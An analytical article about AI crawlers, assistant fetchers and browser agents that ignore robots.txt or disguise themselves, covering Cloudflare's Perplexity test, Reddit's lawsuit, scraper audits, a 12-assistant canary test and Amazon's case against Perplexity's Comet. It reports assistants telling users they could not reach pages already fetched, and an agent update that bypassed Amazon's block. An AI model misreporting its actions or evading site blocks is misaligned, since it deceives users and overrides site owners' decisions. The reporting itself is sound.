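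But Perplexity doesn't need to hide its identity to fetch a page for a user. Perplexity-User already does this under its own name, and the test sites had refused it access. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, the software might use a full browser to retry any page that fails to load, because some sites only work in one. Perplexity did not offer this explanation, and the site owner would be no better off if it were true.

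Perplexity also argued that Cloudflare had wrongly blamed it for 3 to 6 million unrelated daily requests from Browserbase, a company that rents out browsers running in the cloud. Perplexity said it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, for "highly specialized tasks". It accused Cloudflare of concealing its methods, declining to answer questions and publishing an inaccurate diagram of how Perplexity works. It suggested that Cloudflare had either wanted publicity or made a basic mistake.

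Such a mistake is possible. TollBit notes that visits from rented cloud browsers typically look like those of an ordinary Chromium user. Cloudflare says it recognised the disguised crawler with machine learning and network signals, but its post doesn't describe the resulting fingerprint. If the visits to the test domains came through Browserbase, a fingerprint based on them could also match visits by Browserbase's other customers to other sites. Both companies would then be partly right, because Perplexity would have read the test pages through a disguised browser, but most of the millions of similar requests elsewhere would have come from somebody else.

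Misattribution cannot explain Perplexity's answers, though, because an unrelated Browserbase customer had no way to put the text of an unlisted page into them. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* concluded that Perplexity had reframed the core claim instead of disputing it. That is fair about the test domains, which Perplexity's reply doesn't mention. Perplexity did dispute the volume of traffic attributed to it, but in doing so it acknowledged sending some requests through a service whose browsers typically don't identify themselves.

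### How often it happened

Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity made 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and 3 to 6 million disguised ones, which would mean that 11% to 23% of its requests were undeclared. If Perplexity made only 45,000 requests through Browserbase and had no other undeclared traffic, the share would be about 0.2%. The two companies' figures for undeclared requests differ by a factor of at least 67.

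Neither figure is a rate of evasion. Calculating one would require knowing how many of the undeclared requests went to sites that had refused Perplexity, and Cloudflare reported only that the activity covered tens of thousands of domains. A disguised request to a site that allows Perplexity hides the visitor's identity but doesn't get around a ban.

The test domains avoid the attribution problem, and Perplexity's success on all of them suggests that it routinely evaded the ban on similar sites. Cloudflare doesn't say how many domains it tested, but if there were five, and Perplexity had an independent 50% chance of getting past the ban on each, it would succeed on all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

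But few real questions resemble the ones Cloudflare asked. The answers existed only on the test sites, so Perplexity had to open those sites or fail. It can answer a question about a film or a medical condition from many websites, and could skip any that banned it. Perplexity might therefore get past nearly every ban when a question is about one particular site, but do so in only a tiny fraction of its requests overall.

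A better estimate would require a sample of real sites that refuse Perplexity. Each owner could plant a unique detail on a page, ask Perplexity a question that an ordinary user might ask, and check whether the detail appears in the answer. Some sites could use only robots.txt and others only a firewall, to show which kind of ban Perplexity evades. Finding the detail in an answer still wouldn't show that Perplexity had visited the site, because it could have obtained the detail from another source.

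Both companies also had commercial reasons for their positions, since Cloudflare sells tools that block bots and Perplexity's product depends on access to websites. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised crawler for customers who had turned on its AI-blocking rule. Corral and colleagues expected the crawler's behaviour to change once they published, so their results from the summer of 2025 may not describe Perplexity now.

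### Reddit's planted post

Reddit's robots.txt disallows all crawlers that Reddit hasn't approved. Google's crawler can read the site under a licensing deal, and Google shows short extracts from Reddit posts in its search results. A scraping company can collect those results pages and supply them to an AI company. The AI company then has Reddit's text without having sent Reddit a request, so Reddit's robots.txt doesn't apply and its logs contain no violation. The scraper may instead be ignoring Google's robots.txt, and Google's terms forbid automated access that does so.

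Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a New York federal court on 22 October, accuses Perplexity of using this route. It also names three companies that Reddit says scraped Google's results: SerpApi in Texas, Oxylabs in Lithuania and AWMProxy, which sells access to proxy servers. In May 2024, Reddit told Perplexity to stop scraping, and Perplexity replied that it would respect Reddit's robots.txt. Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose forty-fold, according to an outside analysis that Reddit cites. If the text came from scraped search results, Perplexity could have obtained it without violating Reddit's robots.txt.

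Reddit created a test post that, it says, "could only be crawled by Google's search engine". Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the post's contents. Reddit concluded that Perplexity, the other defendants or both must have scraped the text from Google's results.

Cloudflare's and Reddit's planted tests detect different things. Anyone with an ordinary browser and the address could open Cloudflare's pages, so that test could reveal a disguised visit to the site. Reddit says it blocked direct access, which would leave Google as the only source. Cloudflare's test couldn't detect the purchase of search results, because no search engine had indexed the domains. ChatGPT's good result in that test is therefore no evidence about whether it gets content from purchased search results. Search Engine Land's *Reddit sues Perplexity, SerpApi over scraping Google Search data* links SerpApi to OpenAI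 as well, and says this is why Google results sometimes appeared in ChatGPT.

In a March court filing, Perplexity (2026) dismissed Reddit's inference as speculation based on a single post. It stressed that Reddit could not say which company had done the scraping and did not allege that any defendant had taken the text from Reddit itself. Reddit had reported a surge of requests from home internet addresses in January 2026, but had not tied it to a particular defendant. Perplexity said that the text passed from users to Reddit, then to Google, then to a scraper and finally to Perplexity, and that Perplexity itself had not broken through any barrier.

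These objections limit what the post can prove, but they don't explain how its text reached Perplexity. That depends partly on how Reddit kept out everyone except Google's crawler, which the complaint doesn't describe. If Reddit recognised the crawler only by its user-agent string, a program posing as Googlebot could have read the post directly. If Reddit also checked the visitor's IP address, this is very unlikely. Google also supplies search results in bulk to some partners. Reddit says that none of the defendants is one, but a partner could have passed the text on.

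The complaint also contains figures that Reddit obtained from Google by subpoena, for automated access to results pages with Reddit content:

| Company | Results pages, 1–13 July 2025 |
|---|---|
| SerpApi | 1.84 billion |
| Oxylabs | 0.78 billion |
| AWMProxy | 0.48 billion |
| Total | 3.11 billion |

That is about 239 million pages a day, but the figures cover all three companies' customers and don't show how many of the pages went to Perplexity. The planted post links Perplexity to text from Google's results, but it is only one case. Together, the figures and the post suggest a large trade in which Perplexity took part at least once, directly or through a supplier.

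### Where Reddit's case stands

Reddit's main claims rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The measure at issue is SearchGuard rather than Reddit's robots.txt. Google uses SearchGuard to keep automated programs out of its search results. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity first asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026, arguing that a company isn't liable for merely buying scraped data. Reddit amended its complaint in February to allege that Perplexity had used SerpApi's tools itself.

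Judge Paul Engelmayer refused to dismiss the main DMCA claims, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026), published on 31 July. He reasoned that SearchGuard can count as an access control even though people can read the results freely, much as a door that recognises residents' faces still controls access to a house, according to a law firm's summary of the ruling, Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). He also found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented SearchGuard, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity had run the queries. He dismissed the claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment, along with a separate DMCA claim against SerpApi. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Reddit's planted post worked as described.

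Another judge, in California, dismissed Google's own DMCA lawsuit against SerpApi in July but allowed Google to refile it. Engelmayer said the two cases differed because Reddit had described specific terms of its agreement with Google, whereas Google had said little more than that it held licences.

In a blog post quoted by The Salem News, SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, objects that Reddit's users, not Reddit, own their posts. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt agrees, and adds that SerpApi was scraping Google, which is not the company suing. Reddit replies that it owns the copyright in tens of thousands of posts and comments it wrote itself, and the judge accepted this as enough for the case to continue.

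SerpApi has also made an antitrust counterclaim. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) reports the allegation that Bing, DuckDuckGo and two smaller search engines lost access to Reddit on 1 July 2024, six months before Google introduced SearchGuard. Engelmayer has paused evidence-gathering on the counterclaim until he decides whether to dismiss it. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, he has also allowed part of the case against Oxylabs to continue, and the lawsuit is proceeding without AWMProxy, which Reddit has been unable to find. As of early December 2026, the court had not decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

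### What scraping companies sell

TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) covers nearly 40 companies that sell scraping services or the tools behind them. Some supply search results, others rent out browsers or internet connections, and some do the whole job and deliver the finished text. TollBit says AI developers combine these services with their own crawlers and turn to more sophisticated ones where they meet resistance. TollBit's public index lists whether each service follows robots.txt by default, and many don't.

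TollBit bought top-tier subscriptions to several scraping services and ran them against 30 well-known publishers' sites, some with paywalls and some without. TollBit's *Scraper Audit Tool* reports that only three of the sites blocked every attempt. A site failed if even one scraper got through, so some of the other 27 may have blocked most attempts. The three successful sites withheld the article on the server until they had checked the reader's access. Paywalls that send the whole article and then hide it in the reader's browser consistently failed.

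TollBit also pointed the scrapers at its own server, and none of them requested robots.txt before taking the page. All presented themselves as ordinary browsers. This is more direct evidence about robots.txt than the publisher test, because TollBit could see every request. But TollBit doesn't say how many scrapers it tested, and it has a commercial interest in the result. The audit also can't show which AI companies buy these services or how much they use them.

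Traffic figures don't settle that either. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, reports that evasive scrapers now generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots. Customers outside AI also use scrapers, such as shops that track competitors' prices, so most of that traffic may have nothing to do with AI companies. But Akamai says some AI companies leave part of their scraping to others.

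TollBit found that advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, which gives companies a reason to use their own crawlers where they can. A company might pay for scraping only where a site blocks its declared bot. Suppose that bot ignores robots.txt and makes 1,000 requests a day for a site's disallowed pages. The owner adds a firewall, so the company stops sending the bot and instead buys the 100 pages it most wants each day. Logs sorted by bot name would show violations falling from 1,000 a day to zero, although the company was still getting 100 disallowed pages a day.

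## Assistants that fetch a page because a user asked

Perplexity replied to Cloudflare that fetching a page for a user isn't crawling, and several larger companies take much the same view. OpenAI, Google and Meta say their user-triggered fetchers may ignore robots.txt or generally do, while Anthropic says its fetcher follows the file. The assistants don't always behave as these statements suggest. In a June 2026 test of 12 assistants, nine fetched a page that robots.txt disallowed, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. The case for exempting fetchers from robots.txt is strong when a user chooses the page, and much weaker when the assistant chooses it or keeps a copy for other users.

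### What the operators promise

| Operator | Program that fetches for users | Stated position on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" |
| Google | Google-NotebookLM, Google-Agent and others | Generally ignores it |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalFetcher | May bypass it |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Follows it |
| Microsoft | None documented for Copilot | Bing respects it, with no stated exception for users' requests |

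The first four companies all justify their exemptions by saying that a user asked for the page. (Search Engine Journal reported Perplexity's position.) That reason fits Google-NotebookLM well, because it fetches addresses that people have added as sources for their own projects. But some of the exempted programs do more than answer a user. Google also lists Feedfetcher, which it describes as "crawling" feeds for Google News.

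Meta has widened its exemption from robots.txt. In 2024, Meta said Meta-ExternalFetcher might bypass robots.txt because a user had initiated the fetch. By August 2026, it had added that the program supports "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities". That work serves Meta at least as much as the person who asked for a page, so the original reason no longer covers everything the program does.

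Anthropic says that all three of its bots honour robots.txt, and that a site which disallows Claude-User prevents Claude from retrieving its pages to answer a question. The company warns that this may make the site less visible to Claude's users. An assistant can therefore obey robots.txt and still compete with those that don't. Obeying it may also restrict Claude less than it seems to, because the canary-page study found that Claude can also draw on Brave's search index. Anthropic deals separately with the browsers it hosts for agents.

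Microsoft's position is the hardest to classify. *Microsoft Copilot*, a page on a reference site about AI search, reports that as of 29 August 2026 Microsoft had documented no user-agent name for the consumer version of its Copilot assistant. Copilot draws on the index that Bing's ordinary crawler collects. If an answer comes entirely from that index, Microsoft does not fetch the page when the user asks.

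Microsoft instead lets owners limit what its AI answers do with a page. Since September 2023, a page tagged NOARCHIVE has stayed out of those answers, and one tagged NOCACHE can appear only as a title, address and short extract. From 1 February 2027, Microsoft will honour new preferences that separate AI training from "grounding" (using a page's text to help generate an answer), according to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026). A third option lets Microsoft's own AI products use the text but withholds it from the grounding services it provides to other companies. These controls apply to the use of the text, so it doesn't matter whether a fetch counts as crawling. But they can only work if Copilot gets its text through Bing, and in the 12-assistant test it didn't.

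### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI used to promise that ChatGPT's browsing would follow robots.txt. It launched the feature in May 2023 and turned it off after ChatGPT accessed text behind paywalls. When the feature returned that September, OpenAI listed "following robots.txt" among the improvements, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols* (2023).

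OpenAI already distinguished users' requests from crawling at that stage. Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT’s responses change*, written when OpenAI had only two bots, quotes the company's statement that ChatGPT-User took "direct actions on behalf of ChatGPT users" and did not crawl automatically. OpenAI now uses this distinction to argue for an exemption from robots.txt, but for about two years it made the same distinction and still promised to follow the file.

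OpenAI removed the promise from its documentation on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. The old version said the robots.txt controls applied to all three of OpenAI's bots at the time. The new version named only OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, and added that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because users initiate its actions. Pieter Serraris, a marketing consultant, noticed the edit, and Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* (2025) reproduced the text with the changes marked. PPC Land concluded that ChatGPT-User "will ignore" robots.txt, but OpenAI's wording leaves open the possibility that it will obey.

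OpenAI has not since reversed the change. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, dated 30 October 2026, it says that its existing crawler controls will "continue to apply and be respected". That promise is narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI's documentation offers robots.txt controls only for the search and training crawlers.

Some reference works are out of date. Known Agents' *What is ChatGPT-User?* still lists the program as one that should follow robots.txt. The AI Agent Index entry for ChatGPT has "Obeys robots.txt" immediately before OpenAI's statement that the rules may not apply. A site owner who relied on either could easily expect too much from a disallow rule.

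OpenAI uses OAI-SearchBot, not ChatGPT-User, to decide which sites appear in ChatGPT's search answers. An owner who disallows both may therefore unintentionally lose the search listing while ChatGPT-User continues to fetch pages, as Search Engine Journal points out.

### The test of 12 assistants

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* is the widest direct comparison of assistants. Its author, Andre Alpar, first published it on 20 June 2026, according to the Search Engine World listing. The team ran the test on one small website of its own:

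1. It created two pages for each assistant, 24 in all, with unguessable addresses and no links leading to them. Robots.txt allowed one page of each pair and disallowed the other.
2. It put a different secret reference number on every page, as a canary.
3. It pasted each address into the assistant's chat by hand, and asked for a summary and the reference number.
4. It logged every request to the pages, then compared the sender's address with the operator's published list and looked up its reverse DNS name.

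The open page is a control. An assistant that reads it but not the disallowed page can evidently open pages on the site, so the rule probably explains the difference.

| Assistant | Name in the request | Source of the request | Fetched the disallowed page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's published addresses | No |
| Claude | Claude-User | Google Cloud | No |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Perplexity's verified addresses | No |
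| Mistral | MistralAI-User | Mistral's own domain | Yes |
| Gemini | Google | A Google proxy service | Yes |
| Meta AI | Meta-WebIndexer | Meta's addresses | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | Chrome on Linux | Diffbot, a scraping company | Yes |
| Grok | Browsers on a Mac | 17 addresses in several countries | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Firefox on Linux | Huawei Cloud | Yes |
| Qwen | Chrome | Proxies in Norway and Turkey | Yes |
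| ERNIE | Baidu's crawler on the open page, false names on the disallowed one | Baidu and other Chinese hosts | Yes |
| Kimi | Browsers, one on a version of Windows that doesn't exist | 10 addresses worldwide | Yes |

Search Engine World reported no case of an assistant inventing a page's contents, but it found assistants telling users that they could not reach pages the server had already delivered. Perplexity did this with a page its fetcher had downloaded successfully. These denials are hard to reconcile with the article's claim that assistants repeated exactly the number on every page they fetched. The server log is better evidence than the assistants' answers, because a study that relied on answers alone would have missed some fetches.

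The test was small, with one site, one round and one attempt per page. A single fetch shows that an assistant can take a disallowed page, but not how often it does. The three passes are weaker evidence, because an assistant that ignored disallow rules half the time would still have had an even chance of passing. If all 12 assistants had obeyed a quarter of the time, three would have passed on average.

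The assistants were probably not all alike, though. Search Engine World credited only four with an honest bot name, and all three that passed were among them. If honest naming were unrelated to obedience, the chance of all three passes falling within that group would be 4 in 220, or 1.8%. That figure makes the pattern look slightly stronger than it is, because nobody had predicted it before seeing the results. It also leaves out Meta AI, whose request carried a name that Meta does document. Including Meta AI in the group raises the chance to 10 in 220, or 4.5%.

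The disallowed pages may also have been less secret than the open ones, because a stranger could have found their full addresses in robots.txt if the file listed them. This possibility matters most for ERNIE, because one of the requests for its disallowed page came from a program identified only as "pc". It matters much less where an assistant repeated the page's reference number in the chat.

The results are mixed when compared with the operators' promises. Gemini's fetch fits Google's stated policy. Meta AI's fetch conflicts with Meta's, because the request came from Meta-WebIndexer, which Meta describes as a search crawler and does not exempt from robots.txt. The crawler might have been using an outdated copy of the file, since Meta says its crawlers may keep one for up to 24 hours and Search Engine World doesn't say how long its rules had been in place. Copilot's request came through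 Diffbot under a browser's name, so Microsoft's promise about Bing's crawler would not have covered it.

ChatGPT and Perplexity did better than their operators promise. In the Duke experiment, ChatGPT-User obeyed a ban on the whole site but not one that left a single folder open. Here it skipped the one disallowed page on an otherwise open site, which complicates that pattern. But TollBit found that in the first half of 2026 it reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it. The type of request could explain the difference, since Search Engine World's users pasted in an address and many users just ask a question, but neither source tests this.

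### One page for one person?

The operators' comparison with a browser works best when a user pastes a link into an assistant and asks for a summary. The user could have opened the page and copied the text into the chat, and the site would have received a request either way. Search Engine Journal argues similarly that robots.txt exists to control bots that index pages, whereas NotebookLM's fetcher helps a user work with a particular page. Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (2024) predicts that AI agents will have a different purpose from search crawlers and read far fewer pages. It leaves open whether RFC 9309 should expand to cover agents or whether they need their own rules.

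This argument fits the 12-assistant test, because a person chose every page. It fits less well when somebody asks which dishwasher to buy and the assistant decides which pages to open and how many. Unlike a browser, which goes where its user clicks, the assistant is then doing part of a crawler's job, even if it stops after one question.

PPC Land says that ChatGPT handles over 1 billion searches a week, or about 1,650 a second. That volume alone doesn't make the fetches crawling, since a billion searches by people with browsers would also produce an enormous number of page loads. The number of requests per question is more relevant. In the 12-assistant test, one prompt to Grok about one page brought requests from 17 addresses, in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil, so the person using Grok would have looked like 17 visitors in the site's log. A browser may also send dozens of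 requests for one page, to collect its images and scripts, but they normally come from one address.

Grok was the extreme case, and caching can instead reduce the number of fetches. In TollBit's test with changing pages, ChatGPT fetched a fresh copy after about 30 minutes. If all of ChatGPT's users shared each copy, it would fetch a page at most 48 times a day. If 10,000 people asked about the page in a day, each fetch would serve about 208 of them, and the server would have far less work than if they had all visited in browsers. But the fetch would no longer be one person's visit, because 207 other people would get their answers from a copy the company had saved. A browser also saves copies of pages, but only for the person using it. Claude was still using its copy after 16 days, which looks more like a small search index than a browser.

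Caching therefore weakens both sides' main arguments. The more users share cached copies, the less load the fetches cause and the less they resemble individual browsing. An operator can't easily claim both that its assistant puts little load on servers because it reuses pages and that each fetch counts as browsing by the user who asked.

Site owners also object that the user may never visit their site. Known Agents says that ChatGPT's answers often link back to the page, and PPC Land reports that visits from ChatGPT have grown 25-fold, though they remain far below those from search engines. The loss of visits may be serious, but it doesn't show that the fetch is crawling. Fox explains that Google's AI Overviews draw on pages already in the search index, and that nothing crawls the site when the answer appears. The owner can therefore lose a visit without any new request to the site. An owner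 who mainly wants readers needs a rule about how the text is used, such as Microsoft's grounding preference, more than a rule about who may fetch it.

A similar objection is that no human reads the page, but its strength depends on how much of the page reaches the user. Google Read Aloud, another program on Google's exempt list, fetches a page and speaks it to the person who asked, who gets roughly what a reader would. Someone who gets two sentences based on eight pages hasn't read any of them, so it would be odd to treat both cases as browsing just because a user requested them.

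On balance, the exemption is reasonable when a user names a page and the assistant fetches it once for that user. It is hard to justify when the assistant chooses the pages, when the company reuses its copies for other people, or when the company is evaluating its own AI. The operators don't distinguish between these cases in their policies.

### What compliance can mean here

Whether ChatGPT-User complies with OpenAI's own policy is almost impossible to judge, because "may not apply" is consistent with both skipping a disallowed page and fetching it. Anthropic's promise is easier to test, because a single verified fetch of a disallowed page by Claude-User, after the rule has had time to take effect, would break it.

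A program can fetch a disallowed page without its operator breaking a promise. Researchers can identify the fetch from server logs whatever the operator's policy, which is how TollBit counts bypasses. Whether the fetch broke a promise also depends on the operator's stated policy at the time. In March 2025, ChatGPT-User fetched a page from a disallowed directory while OpenAI still promised to follow robots.txt. The same fetch a year later, under the same robots.txt rule, would have broken no promise. If researchers counted only broken promises, an operator could improve its record by removing the promise from its documentation.

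An old ban on all robots may predate assistants, but a disallow rule that names ChatGPT-User leaves little doubt that the owner wants to block fetches made for users, because OpenAI uses that name only for actions that users initiate. OpenAI can choose not to follow such a rule, but it can't reasonably say that the owner meant something else. The fairest measure would count fetches of disallowed pages only on sites that name the fetcher, and give the operator's stated policy alongside the result.

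Site owners can't reliably stop these fetches with any rule based on the fetcher's name. Fox advises them to have the server return a 403 to requests with the fetcher's user-agent string. That would work on ChatGPT-User, and in the 12-assistant test it could also have stopped Mistral and Meta AI, and perhaps Gemini. The other six assistants that fetched the disallowed page used browser names or false ones, so the server couldn't have identified them by name.

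## Agents that operate an ordinary browser

A browser agent can log in, fill in forms and place orders as well as fetch pages. It works in an ordinary browser, which does not check robots.txt. Amazon has sued Perplexity because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shops on Amazon without identifying itself. In August 2026, an appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity, finding that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the site. The security firm DataDome saw requests from such agents more than quadruple between August and September 2026, though they are still a tiny share of AI traffic. Researchers have studied how to recognise these agents but have done little to test what the agents do when a site's rules conflict with a task.

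### How an agent reaches a page

A crawler's developer can decide whether it obeys robots.txt with one line of code. In simplified form, the check looks like this:

```
if robots_txt_allows("ExampleBot", address):
    fetch(address)
```

The crawler checks robots.txt before every request. If the developer deletes this check, the crawler will fetch disallowed pages on every site it visits. A few visits to a test site can therefore reveal a lot about how the crawler behaves elsewhere, unless the developer has made exceptions.

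A browser agent has no such line unless its developer adds one. Comet is a web browser with an optional AI assistant, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary of the appeals court's opinion, describes how it works. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find a kettle on Amazon:

1. Comet, running on the user's own computer, loads a page from Amazon as any browser would.
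2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click on the search box.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the process repeats with the next screen.

If the user is logged in to Amazon, the assistant can use the account too. None of these steps involves robots.txt, and a screenshot of a product page doesn't show what the file contains.

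Other agents run on their operator's computers. Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Its requests still come from a browser, but the browser is in a data centre instead of the user's home.

*Whose Agent Are You* (2026), a fingerprinting study, points out that traditional bots often follow a fixed routine, whereas a web agent chooses its actions based on what it finds on the page. Whether an agent follows a site's rule can therefore depend on its developer, its model and its user. The developer can block the agent from visiting the site. The model may either stop or continue when it encounters a warning on the page. The user can tell the agent to ignore such a warning or to stop if it encounters one. The same agent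 might obey a rule for one user and break it for another, so a few test visits would reveal much less about an agent than about a crawler.

### Amazon's demand and Perplexity's answer

The dispute began with an earlier Perplexity product, "Buy with Pro". In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter sent to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that in November 2024 the feature was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed. He wrote that Perplexity had agreed to stop, and to keep its AI agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms.

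In the summer of 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's assistant using its store. Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. In early August, Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon added a technical block. Kaba says Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours that bypassed the block. This is one side's account, written shortly before a lawsuit, though Wilson Sonsini also reports that Amazon's blocks failed to keep Comet out.

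In the letter, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Chrome, to identify the agent whenever it operated in the store, and to respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do there. Amazon's Conditions of Use, which its customers accept, already required agents to identify themselves.

Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported on 21 August that Amazon had added six more AI crawlers to its robots.txt file. Amazon could not have written a similar rule for Comet's assistant, which had no user-agent name of its own, so robots.txt was little help against it.

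Perplexity had a commercial reason not to identify the assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize the assistant and block it. Even if Comet needed Chrome's name for pages to display properly, Perplexity could have identified the assistant another way, such as by signing its requests. That would also have let Amazon distinguish the assistant from a person shopping in Comet, which a new name for the whole browser would not.

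Perplexity publicly replied that "user agents are exactly that: agents of the user" and differ from crawlers, scrapers and bots. It argued that Comet's assistant therefore needs only the user's permission, according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), complained of "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" shoppers with. Amazon has a further interest in the outcome because it demonstrated its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", in April 2025.

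The argument is stronger for Comet than for the disguised fetches that Cloudflare reported, because Comet runs on the user's computer and uses the user's own account, and Amazon may get an order from the visit. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says deal openly with restaurants. That comparison fits Buy with Pro better than Comet, because Perplexity placed Buy with Pro orders through its own accounts.

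Still, users can't give an agent permission on a site's behalf, just as a gym member can lend a friend a membership card but the gym can turn the friend away. Amazon also had reasons to want to know when an agent was shopping. Kaba says that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and cites reports that attackers could hijack the assistant with instructions hidden in web pages.

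### What the courts have decided

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the assistant out while the case continued. The rulings so far have concerned that request:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Granted the injunction |
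| March 2026 | Ninth Circuit appeals court | Suspended the injunction during the appeal |
| 4 August 2026 | Ninth Circuit, three judges | Lifted the injunction and returned the case to the district court |
| 10 September 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Rejected Amazon's further bid, leaving the August ruling in place |

In March, District Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, a company that had kept accessing Facebook after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.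 The suspensions described by Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) kept the injunction from ever taking effect.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The judges found that Perplexity does not communicate with those computers directly, because the browser on the user's machine loads the pages, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and return instructions. They also rejected the view that Perplexity uses the assistant as a tool to gain access, holding that the user gains access with the assistant's help. The assistant itself could not be responsible either, since the law is about access by a person.

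The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, FindLaw reports.

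The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, called the August decision right both legally and technically. It had argued that only Comet's users access Amazon's servers. But the judges limited the decision to the two anti-hacking laws. They said they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users.

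The question of who entered the system suits a hacking law but is less helpful for deciding who ignored a site's rule. The user chose to shop on Amazon, but Perplexity chose not to identify the assistant and, by Amazon's account, released the update that got past the block. Many users may not have known about the block. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users instead.

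The ruling also gives developers an incentive to build agents that are harder for sites to detect. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. An agent in the user's own browser fits that advice, and is the hardest kind for sites to distinguish from its user. Cloud agents are easier to spot, but the court's reasoning may protect them less because their operators' computers contact the site directly.

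### Muse and the turn to contract law

Amazon blocked Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that people who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them.

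The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin says both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. A customer's agreement with Amazon doesn't automatically bind the company that made the customer's browser, so Amazon may need to show that Perplexity also accepted the Conditions of Use or caused customers to break them. The accounts Perplexity managed in 2024 could matter because Perplexity may have accepted terms when it opened them.

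Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the claim was that those servers never contact Amazon's, Amazon is disputing the main fact behind the August ruling.

### How much traffic comes from browser agents

*Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a DataDome report that put AI agent traffic at nearly 25 billion requests in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% on the previous quarter. DataDome uses "AI agent" broadly enough to include crawlers, and two of Meta's crawlers made 49.7% of those requests. DataDome also sells protection against automated traffic, so alarming figures about agents help its business.

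Browser agents made 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September. September's total was about 0.7% of an average month's AI traffic in that quarter. Although Muse only became fully available on 22 September, it accounted for a third of that month's browser-agent requests and about two fifths of the increase since August. Excluding Muse, September's total was 38.7 million, roughly three times August's. ChatGPT's cloud browser made the most requests.

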